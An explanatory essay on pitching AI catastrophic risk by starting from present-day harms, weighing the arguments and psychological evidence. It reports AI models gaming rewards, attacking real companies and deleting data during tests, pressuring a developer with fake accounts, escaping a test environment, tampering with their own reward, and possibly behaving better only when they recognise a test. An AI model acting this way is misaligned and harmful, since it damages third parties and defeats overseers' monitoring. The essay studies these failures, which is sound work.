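# Pitching AI risk by starting from present-day harms: the reasons for it, the objections and the evidence

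## What the approach is and where it came from

Many people who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe explain that belief to newcomers by starting with present-day harms. These are harms that AI systems already do, or that many people think they do, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, deepfakes, and chatbots that hurt the children who use them. The speaker then moves step by step to more capable systems with more power over people's lives, and finally to catastrophic risk, the chance of very large-scale harm from AI. This includes existential risk, the chance that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose its prospects. An argument in this order is a bridging pitch.

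*How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives a short version of the whole pitch. It advises mentioning real incidents first, such as deepfake frauds that tricked executives, AI systems that resorted to blackmail despite safety training, and ChatGPT encouraging a teenager's suicide. The speaker then appeals to common sense by saying that nobody would drive a car without brakes or board an untested plane. The guide calls it "a small step" from there to point out that future systems will be far more capable and the stakes far higher, and it covers this step in one sentence, although most of the argument depends on it.

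The main alternative is the extinction-first pitch, in which the speaker opens by saying that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favours it. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that milder messages are useless at best because they do not focus attention on the real problem, and that they may do harm because listeners can tell when something is fishy.

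Other campaigners talk only about present-day harms. Someone who wants to protect teenagers from chatbots can open with the same stories as the bridging speaker but never mention extinction, either because they think the harm is reason enough to act or because they find the catastrophe far-fetched. An audience might not be able to tell the two speakers apart for the first few minutes.

### Three versions of the pitch

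People who recommend starting from present-day harms often have different claims in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the technical version, the speaker argues that today's AI failures and a future catastrophe would have the same cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes an example the speaker could use, an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no mess. Such a robot might disable its own vision, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. This is specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal objective it was given in a way its designers did not want. The speaker then asks the audience to imagine the same flaw in a system that runs a power grid and can anticipate its operators' attempts to correct it. The result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer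 correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

The recruitment version is the claim that people who join over one harm will come to care about the larger one. For example, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, pictures a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the neighbourhood school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. John Sherman, who heads a group called the AI Risk Network and whose own main concern is extinction, wants advocates to seek out all of these people, taking "side roads to get to the destination". In the article, one such road runs from job loss to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence bit by bit, rather than in a single takeover, as AI takes on economic, political and cultural roles.

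The policy version of the approach is the claim that laws passed to address present harms will also restrain catastrophic risk. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) gave the example of a law that makes the operators of systems that steer what citizens see be transparent about those systems and accountable for them. Such a law would protect people from manipulation now. They argued that it would also help guard against a much worse outcome, in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on every later one.

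One of the three claims can easily hold where another fails. An engineer may grant that the cleaning robot and the runaway system share a flaw, and do nothing about it. A parent may join a campaign for safer chatbots and stop campaigning once it succeeds. A legislature may require chatbot companies to check their users' ages, which would not affect the training of the most powerful systems. A testing requirement could also restrain dangerous systems even if none of its supporters ever thought about extinction. The recruitment and policy versions both depend on spillover, the extension of concern or of law from one harm to another. The technical version can be true without spillover, though a speaker who wants the audience to act on it will need some.

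Some advocates combine these versions into a sequence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes that worries about jobs and children can mobilise people to act, for example by signing a petition or protesting. Mobilisation would raise AI's salience, meaning its rank among the problems people consider important, and salience would create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks in general. The last step is the weak one, because people who demand protection for their jobs are not necessarily demanding limits on superintelligence. The paper's message test also compared themes one at a time, so it cannot show whether concern about one theme leads to concern about another.

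### The two camps

The bridging pitch uses examples from researchers on present-day harms to support a conclusion held by researchers on existential risk. The first group usually works under the name of AI ethics, on subjects such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the second usually works under the name of AI safety. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her complaint is an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present-day harms. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they reconcile around their shared interest in AI.

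In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reported that people focused on near-term problems thought the long-term worries were overblown, while some people focused on long-term problems thought theirs were far more important than any near-term ones. They also quoted the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

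*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) provides the best measurement of the split. It analyses 6,442 papers from twelve major machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, even though the themes of the two fields overlap considerably. However, people who never write together may still agree. The figures also cover researchers, while the public that a bridging pitch addresses mostly belongs to neither camp.

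### From a research agenda to a public warning

The technical version began as advice to engineers. When Amodei and colleagues, then at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published their paper in 2016, public discussion of AI accidents had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives. They thought this led to imprecise speculation, and wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They defined an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system whose designer intended something else, and sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. If the objective is right, it may be impractical to check often, or the system may still do damage while experimenting or because it learned from poor data.

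*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave three reasons to expect these problems to matter more as AI advanced. Complex environments contain more things that a system could damage. A system may have to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way. And a program that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, whereas one that controls an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct. The paper contains most of the later bridging pitch but not its ending, since the introduction mentions the longer-term implications of powerful AI only in passing before returning to engineering. Its categories did not fit every real case neatly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of them with real-world uses of AI and identified aspects of the failures that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

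Two popular books brought the idea to general readers. One was *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Russell criticised what he called the standard model of AI, in which, as 80,000 Hours summarised it, developers measure intelligence as the ability to achieve a definite, fully known objective. Since people can rarely state exactly what they want, a machine that pursues the stated objective will sometimes do things they would never accept. Using social media as an example, he argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this a bold and surprising claim and questioned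 the evidence for it. Any bridging pitch runs this risk, because doubts about the opening example carry over to whatever the speaker builds on it.

Russell's route from small errors to loss of control is clearest in the off-switch game, a model he developed with collaborators. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explained it through a hotel booking. A robot can book an expensive room for Harriet, but it has only a rough estimate of the room's value to her, from −40 to +60 with an average of +10. If it simply books, the expected value is +10. If it asks first, Harriet can refuse a room she would not want, which makes the outcome worth 0 instead of a negative amount. The expected value then rises to +18 if every value in the range is equally likely. A robot that is unsure what Harriet wants therefore does better by leaving her able to switch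 it off, while a robot that is certain gains nothing from asking. Russell claims that the certainty that could lead a robot to book an unwanted room would also remove a much more capable machine's reason to accept being shut down.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) went further in joining the two fields. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian said that when he began full-time work on the book in 2016, he saw researchers on long-term safety and on the ethics of big data "really colliding". He suspected that both groups shared the project of getting machine-learning systems to do what people want, whether the system is a six-parameter formula that recommends parole or a language model with 100 billion parameters. About half the people he consulted agreed. By 2021 Christian thought opinion had moved his way, though he was judging the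 reception of his own thesis.

Meanwhile, academics tried to reconcile the camps. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They argued that policies and research directions chosen now could shape long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use forecasting from those focused on the long term.

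Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate at least four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Research on the distant effects of today's systems, such as an injustice that becomes permanent, fits neither label. A speaker making a bridging pitch from chatbots to catastrophe asks listeners to move to more advanced systems and to effects that are more distant, less certain and more extreme, all at once. A listener who accepts that systems will grow more capable may still balk at the loss of certainty.

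Stix and Maas argued that the camps did not need to agree on reasons. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which parties support the same measure for different reasons because they cannot resolve their dispute and need to act urgently. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent, and their candidates for AI included rules on military uses and measures against disinformation. They warned that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, and can shrink to vague principles that commit nobody to anything. Their proposal is the policy version of the approach without the aim of changing anyone's mind about extinction. They took no side on the technical version, and asked whether the observed failures of current systems are small proofs of concept for later failures or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted.

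These earlier arguments reached a fairly small readership. The extinction-first pitch reached the general public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had advised seven years earlier against leading with extreme scenarios. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion and make known how many experts shared the concern. The statement does not link extinction risk to present-day harms, although in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)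 the Center did call it crucial to address the harms that people already feel.

### Why the choice became a live dispute

By 2025, after two years of public warnings, advocates disagreed about what the warnings had achieved. Trippenbach and colleagues thought they had achieved very little. They reported that web searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a sign of curiosity, but these data don't show that people who looked up regulation went on to think about catastrophe. Soares, by contrast, concluded that year that people were ready for blunt talk, because national security professionals and other prominent readers had praised his book before publication. Those endorsements were invited, so they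 are a poor guide to the general public's views.

In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who spoke to Transformer, concluded from it that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a popular movement would take up everyone's concerns and drop existential risk. They disagree about whether concern over present-day harms spreads to existential risk, and neither offered a measurement of this.

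Extinction then became headline news without being introduced through present-day harms. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) recounted in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was more than 10 per cent, and that days later Amodei called for companies and countries to pace the technology together. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) described a mother who read such warnings on her phone after taking her children to school and stopped still in the street.

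Some commentators responded by pointing back to nearer dangers. Franzen worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, and Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worried more about economic and social upheaval. Others suspected that the warnings were a publicity trick or a diversion from near-term harms, which Alexander (2026) tried to refute in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. The old picture of two camps had become too simple, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, described a range of competing factions. An advocate who opens with chatbots or jobs can now expect that part of the audience has already heard the extinction warning and perhaps formed an opinion of it.

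## Whether today's failures are evidence of future catastrophe

The technical version of the bridging pitch is an extrapolation from small failures to large ones. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. A failure that AI systems show today has a particular cause. This is false if the speaker has picked the wrong cause. When a chatbot harms a child, for example, the trouble may lie in a company's decision to market it to children and not in how the model learned.
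2. That cause persists or grows as systems become more capable. This is false if capability cures the problem, for instance because a cleverer system understands what people meant and acts on it.
3. Correction does not keep pace. This is false if engineers remove flaws about as fast as new ones appear, and if the remedies for small failures also work on large ones.
4. The stakes rise as systems become more capable and people put them in charge of more. This is false if people keep unreliable systems away from anything important, or if defences improve enough to limit the damage.

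The "small step" in the Center for AI Safety's guide skips the second and third premises, where most of the disagreement lies. The evidence on all four premises comes from engineering and philosophy, and it concerns whether the inference from near-term harms to long-term ones is sound, not how audiences respond to it.

### One failure followed through the argument

Real AI systems have failed in the same way as the imaginary robot that hides mess instead of cleaning it. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic was training a model called Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. One of the rewards was meant to encourage honesty, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model kept gaming it by adding disclaimers and caveats. The company discarded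 three days of training and changed the tasks. Although Mythos Preview was a complex system, its failure was as simple as the robot's, because caveats evidently raised the score whether or not they made an answer more honest.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four much more serious incidents, in which models under test entered the systems of outside companies. In each case the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access and had to find a hidden piece of information, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that was installed on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database.

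Other testers had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported this in nine of 43 runs, all with Mythos 5. In one, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) discussed a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

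The OpenAI case, an example of specification gaming on a large scale, is the closest match to the cleaning robot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it and concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The cause of Anthropic's incidents is less clear. The company first described them as closer to operational failures, and a commentator at WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, likewise called the Hugging Face attack a human failure to control the agents. But an open connection explains only how a model reached outside systems, not why it attacked them. Anthropic later re-ran Mythos 5 from several points in its incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible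 harm but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

To test whether cheating in training could produce behaviour like this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything so extreme. This is the best evidence for a common cause, because the training was the main difference. It doesn't establish that the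 real incidents came about the same way. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on, although one would expect them to if the rewards were teaching it.

It is harder to say whether the cause persists in more capable models, because the latest results point to improvement. Anthropic put eleven models through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and scored them from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older models had median scores of 5 to 7, Mythos 5 had 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had 1. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and the two newer models about 30 per cent. These results suggest that greater capability does not always make the flaw worse.

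The newer models may be better at noticing a test. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Until someone settles that, a speaker can fairly say that the flaw persists in more capable models, but not that it grows with capability.

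Correction did fall behind for a time. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for repair. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

Commercial judgement also played a part. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company had doubted the quality of the tasks and has since called leaving them out a mistake. A speaker who says that nobody knows how to correct these systems would be overstating the case, since Anthropic had at least part of a remedy and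 did not use it.

The stakes clearly rose between the two failures, from unnecessary caveats to a company's deleted records. Anthropic regarded the faults as known ones with more severe consequences, which is what one would expect if the bridging pitch is right. A falling failure rate does not necessarily make up for that severity. If the rate drops from 80 to 30 per cent while the damage from each failure triples from one unit to three, the expected damage per attempt rises from 0.8 units to 0.9. Total damage rises further if people use the system more often.

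Even so, a series of growing accidents may never reach a catastrophe. The speaker also has to argue that some failure would be beyond recovery, which the incidents support less well. In Anthropic's four cases, the models worked alone, kept to the assigned exercise and did not hide their tracks, and one stopped when it realised that its target was real. OpenAI's agents came somewhat closer to loss of control, since noze reported that about 700 of some 1,200 took part in the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. The incidents are good evidence that a capable model may do real damage for the sake of a trivial task, but weaker evidence that it would resist correction. Much of the analysis is also Anthropic's study of its own products, though METR has agreed to check that analysis.

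### Present harms as part of the catastrophe

The arguments so far treat present failures as evidence of a flaw that might later cause a catastrophe. Another argument treats present harms as early parts of the catastrophe itself, and it gives the strongest support for continuity between present and future risks.

The main distinction, between decisive and accumulative risks, comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually brought about by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but whose combined effect may be irreversible.

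The paper illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Five harms have been building up: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the distrust that follows from it, economic upheaval, and violations of rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people do not trust one another enough to restore order after years of deepfakes, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

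On this account, deepfakes already do some of the damage that could lead to collapse, so a speaker need not show that they have the same cause as a runaway superintelligence. The speaker does have to show that such harms compound faster than societies repair them, and that the final collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how fast a shock can travel, but it did not cause an irreversible collapse, so it only partly supports the reply.

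Gradual disempowerment does not require a disaster to trigger it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people.

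If AI can do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms to use it and puts those that insist on close human oversight at a disadvantage. Wages shrink, and households have less influence as customers. A state that taxes AI profits instead of its citizens' labour has less reason to represent those citizens. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have slowed the process.

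People might remain prosperous for some time while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot meet their basic needs. Neither requires an AI system to disobey anyone, so eliminating specification gaming would not prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

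Both accounts are weakest in their treatment of resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology is full of people who interpreted what was happening to them, organised and changed its course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by arguing that economic pressure would wear down political and cultural resistance. Neither side has measured which force would be stronger. A successful bridging pitch would be some evidence for Jedlička's view, because workers who organise over lost jobs are the opposition that the scenarios leave out.

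### How well each harm connects

Campaigners use many different harms as openings, and the four premises do not hold equally well for all of them.

| Present-day harm | Catastrophe it might lead to | What links them | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming and reckless agents | Loss of control | Training that rewards a score in place of what people wanted | Strong, if correction falls behind |
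| Job loss and concentrated power | Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that no longer need people's work | Strong in theory, with little evidence so far |
| Chatbots that harm users | Release of a dangerous system | Weak testing and pressure to please customers | Moderate |
| Biased decisions | None directly | Reliance on systems that few people can check | Weak |
| Data-centre costs | None | The same industry | Little or none |

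Several writers link job loss to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford to live. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists the concentration of power among a few people alongside loss of control, and gives extreme inequality as one way power could become concentrated. In that scenario, other humans, rather than AI, disempower people.

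But a round of layoffs is poor evidence for any of this. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI outperforming people at almost every kind of work, which would leave displaced workers with no other jobs to move into. Earlier machines also destroyed jobs, but people found others. A speaker who opens with layoffs has a plausible mechanism, but still needs a separate argument that AI would replace people in nearly all work.

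The link between chatbot failures and a future catastrophe is company behavior. The flaw that leads a chatbot to encourage a suicidal teenager may have nothing to do with the flaw that would make a powerful system uncontrollable. But if a company released the chatbot after too little testing because customers liked it, the same habits could lead it to release something worse. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 is a mild example of the pressure to please customers. The chatbot story is therefore mainly evidence about whether companies correct problems fast enough, and very weak evidence about how more capable models will behave.

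Bias and data centres are the hardest present-day harms to connect to a future catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's 2040 story includes discriminatory profiling among its violations of rights, but only as a minor part, and it omits energy use, although the paper lists it as a social risk. Kasirzadeh also acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. A campaigner might reply that both harms show AI companies imposing burdens on people who never agreed to them. That complaint is fair, but people also make it about mines and motorways, and it gives no particular reason to expect a catastrophe from AI.

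### Will engineers fix the failures in time?

A listener can accept everything about the 2026 incidents and still expect engineers to fix such faults long before anyone dies. Some evidence supports this expectation. When Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, the copy's median score for biased reasoning fell to 2, compared with 4 for the released version. The company's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix these particular faults.

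The reply is that engineers can only fix what they notice. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the figure rose to about 50 per cent, so the fault that led to the harm also helped to hide it. Fixing faults afterwards works well for accidents that people can see and survive, which includes all of these. It would not help with an accident too severe to recover from, and whether such an accident could happen is a separate dispute.

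### Are the decisive failures of a different kind?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that the failure that matters will come only once AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, and that methods developed on weaker systems will then have to work the first time. On the decisive view, as Kasirzadeh describes it, a superintelligence would use each gain in resources to make further gains, which would make outside intervention steadily harder. If so, the present-day examples in the bridging pitch could mislead an audience. A listener who hears that an AI gamed its reward and that developers fixed it may conclude that the larger problem can also be solved by fixing failures as they appear.

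AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that today's most advanced models seem much more human than the single-minded machines of the classic thought experiments, such as one that turns the solar system into equipment for counting paper clips. A speaker who uses a chatbot's failures as evidence of how such a machine would behave is comparing systems that may have little in common.

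The best reply is that present failures are as much evidence about the developers as about the machines. Anthropic's researchers had full access to Mythos 5 and still disagreed about what it meant to say that the model believed something. If they cannot be sure why this model attacked a company, they have little basis for confidence about a far more capable one. It is also disputed whether newer models behave better only because they recognise tests. If so, developers already face a small version of the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which good behaviour under observation does not predict behaviour when the stakes are real. Present cases can therefore support the claim that there will be a break, though they cannot show at what level of capability it would come. They are weak support for the idea that the path to catastrophe is gradual, which is how bridging speakers often present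 it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject any extrapolation from today's failures to future catastrophe. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet, which businesses and governments will take time to learn to use. They discuss accidents and misuse at length, and expect societies to manage them by ordinary means.

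Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the cleaning-robot argument that nobody would let a system make consequential decisions before it had proved reliable in less critical settings, where a system that took its instructions too literally would fail. They call catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative of the risks they discuss. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they consider a risk speculative when we do not know whether the true risk is zero.

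The 2026 incidents offer evidence for both sides. Mythos 5 got into an outside company's database that nobody had given it authority over. This happened during an exercise before release, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable systems to fail harmlessly. But a properly sealed test environment would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. The repository also removed the harmful software within an hour, and Anthropic then changed its procedures, which is roughly how a normal industry responds to an accident.

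Critics of the framework think it is already failing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough to limit the risk even if systems do not share human aims. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have disproved, or soon will disprove, the framework's predictions that AI would not meaningfully outdo people at forecasting and persuasion. If those predictions are wrong, the case for a slow and manageable transition would be weaker, but that alone would not show that harms compound into a catastrophe.

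Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs, not misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that an attacker can do harm with a technology before organisations adopt it. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of a reckless AI agent. They propose resilience against fast-moving risks, meaning better defences for hospitals, power grids and other exposed systems, and closer screening of orders for biological materials.

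Kasirzadeh expects AI to erode resilience, so much of the disagreement between the two positions is about whether societies will strengthen their defences faster than AI weakens them. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies can, but describe the US government's efforts so far as underwhelming and blame a political system that struggles with ordinary policymaking.

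## Psychological reasons for starting with familiar harms

Many advocates start with present-day harms because they think people cannot easily take in a warning of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who make this case in the most detail, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. A familiar harm, by contrast, is personal, and examples of it come easily to mind.

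They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Psychologists established the mechanisms in other settings, such as memory for word lists, and some are much easier to apply to AI than others. Their message test, in which existential risk scored lowest of six themes, doesn't settle whether the mechanisms apply, because any or none of them could have produced that ranking. The evidence also covers only responses to a single harm or warning, not how listeners respond when a pitch moves from a present-day harm to a catastrophic one.

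### Avoiding thoughts of death

Terror management theory, which social psychologists proposed in 1986, holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by holding on to self-esteem and a shared worldview that gives their lives meaning. The theory says that reminders of death make them defend that worldview harder. In an early experiment, researchers asked municipal court judges to set bond for an alleged prostitute. Judges who had first thought about their own death set a higher bond, which the researchers interpreted as a defence of the moral code she was accused of breaking.

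Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect such a message to catch people's attention and then set off their defences, so most dismiss it. They suggest people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to engage with it.

Punishing someone, as the judges did, is very different from ignoring a warning. The theory's "proximal defences" against conscious thoughts of death look more like ignoring a warning. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives examples such as turning off a news report about the death toll or denying that one is vulnerable. But most of the experiments measure how people defend their worldview after the thought of death has faded. Defending a worldview might lead someone to reject a warning about AI, or to welcome it if they already distrust technology companies.

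The basic effect may also be unreliable. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, cite an older analysis of 277 experiments that found a moderate average correlation of 0.35. Their own five studies used standard procedures and failed to reproduce the effect. In one, some participants wrote about the end of the world, in which all humanity ceases to exist. The researchers expected this to work like thoughts of one's own death. That comparison comes closest to the extinction-first pitch, but they did not pursue it because the ordinary reminder of death had not produced the effect.

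*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reported a larger failed replication. Twenty-one American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people to see whether thinking about death made them prefer a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. About half the laboratories had detailed advice from the original researchers and the rest designed the study themselves, but neither group found the effect. At least one of the original researchers had objected to the timing, because the study ran in the months around Donald Trump's election in 2016.

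Thoughts of death can have a very small effect. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), 3,447 students in 11 countries wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then filled in incomplete words, such as COFF followed by two blanks, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Six of the words could be completed as words related to death, and students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more of them that way than those who had written about dental pain.

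The effect was strongest immediately after the writing, which is evidence against the idea that people begin by suppressing thoughts of death. This weakens the argument about AI, which depends on people suppressing such thoughts. However, results from a word puzzle are a poor guide to whether someone will keep listening to a speaker.

Reviews of the whole literature disagree about how many of its findings are real. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) covers up to 825 studies and concludes that some reflect real effects, but that many individual results may be spurious. It advises researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18, which would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's responses, compared with about 12 per cent for the older figure of 0.35. *An Average Power Primer* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that even 800 statistically significant results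 could all be false positives.

Even a strong effect would not clearly favour the bridging pitch, because a speaker who begins with chatbots and ends with extinction still reminds the audience of death, only later. Trippenbach and colleagues think the present-day story that engaged the public most was Adam Raine's suicide, which is also a reminder of death. They also acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. They explain this by saying that many people then could remember bombed cities, but this suggests that personal experience matters rather than whether a message mentions death.

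### Misjudging exponential growth

Something that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor in every period, but people tend to expect it to grow by roughly the same amount each time. In the story traditionally used to illustrate this, a maharajah agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The last square alone needs about nine quintillion grains. Experiments since the 1970s have confirmed that this bias is widespread, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which it affected even highly educated people who knew about the bias.

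An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that AI systems can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this limit doubles every six months. After six months, the limit is two hours. A listener who expects it to grow by another hour every six months will predict 11 hours after five years. Ten doublings would actually bring it to 1,024 hours, which is about half a year of full-time work and more than 90 times the listener's estimate.

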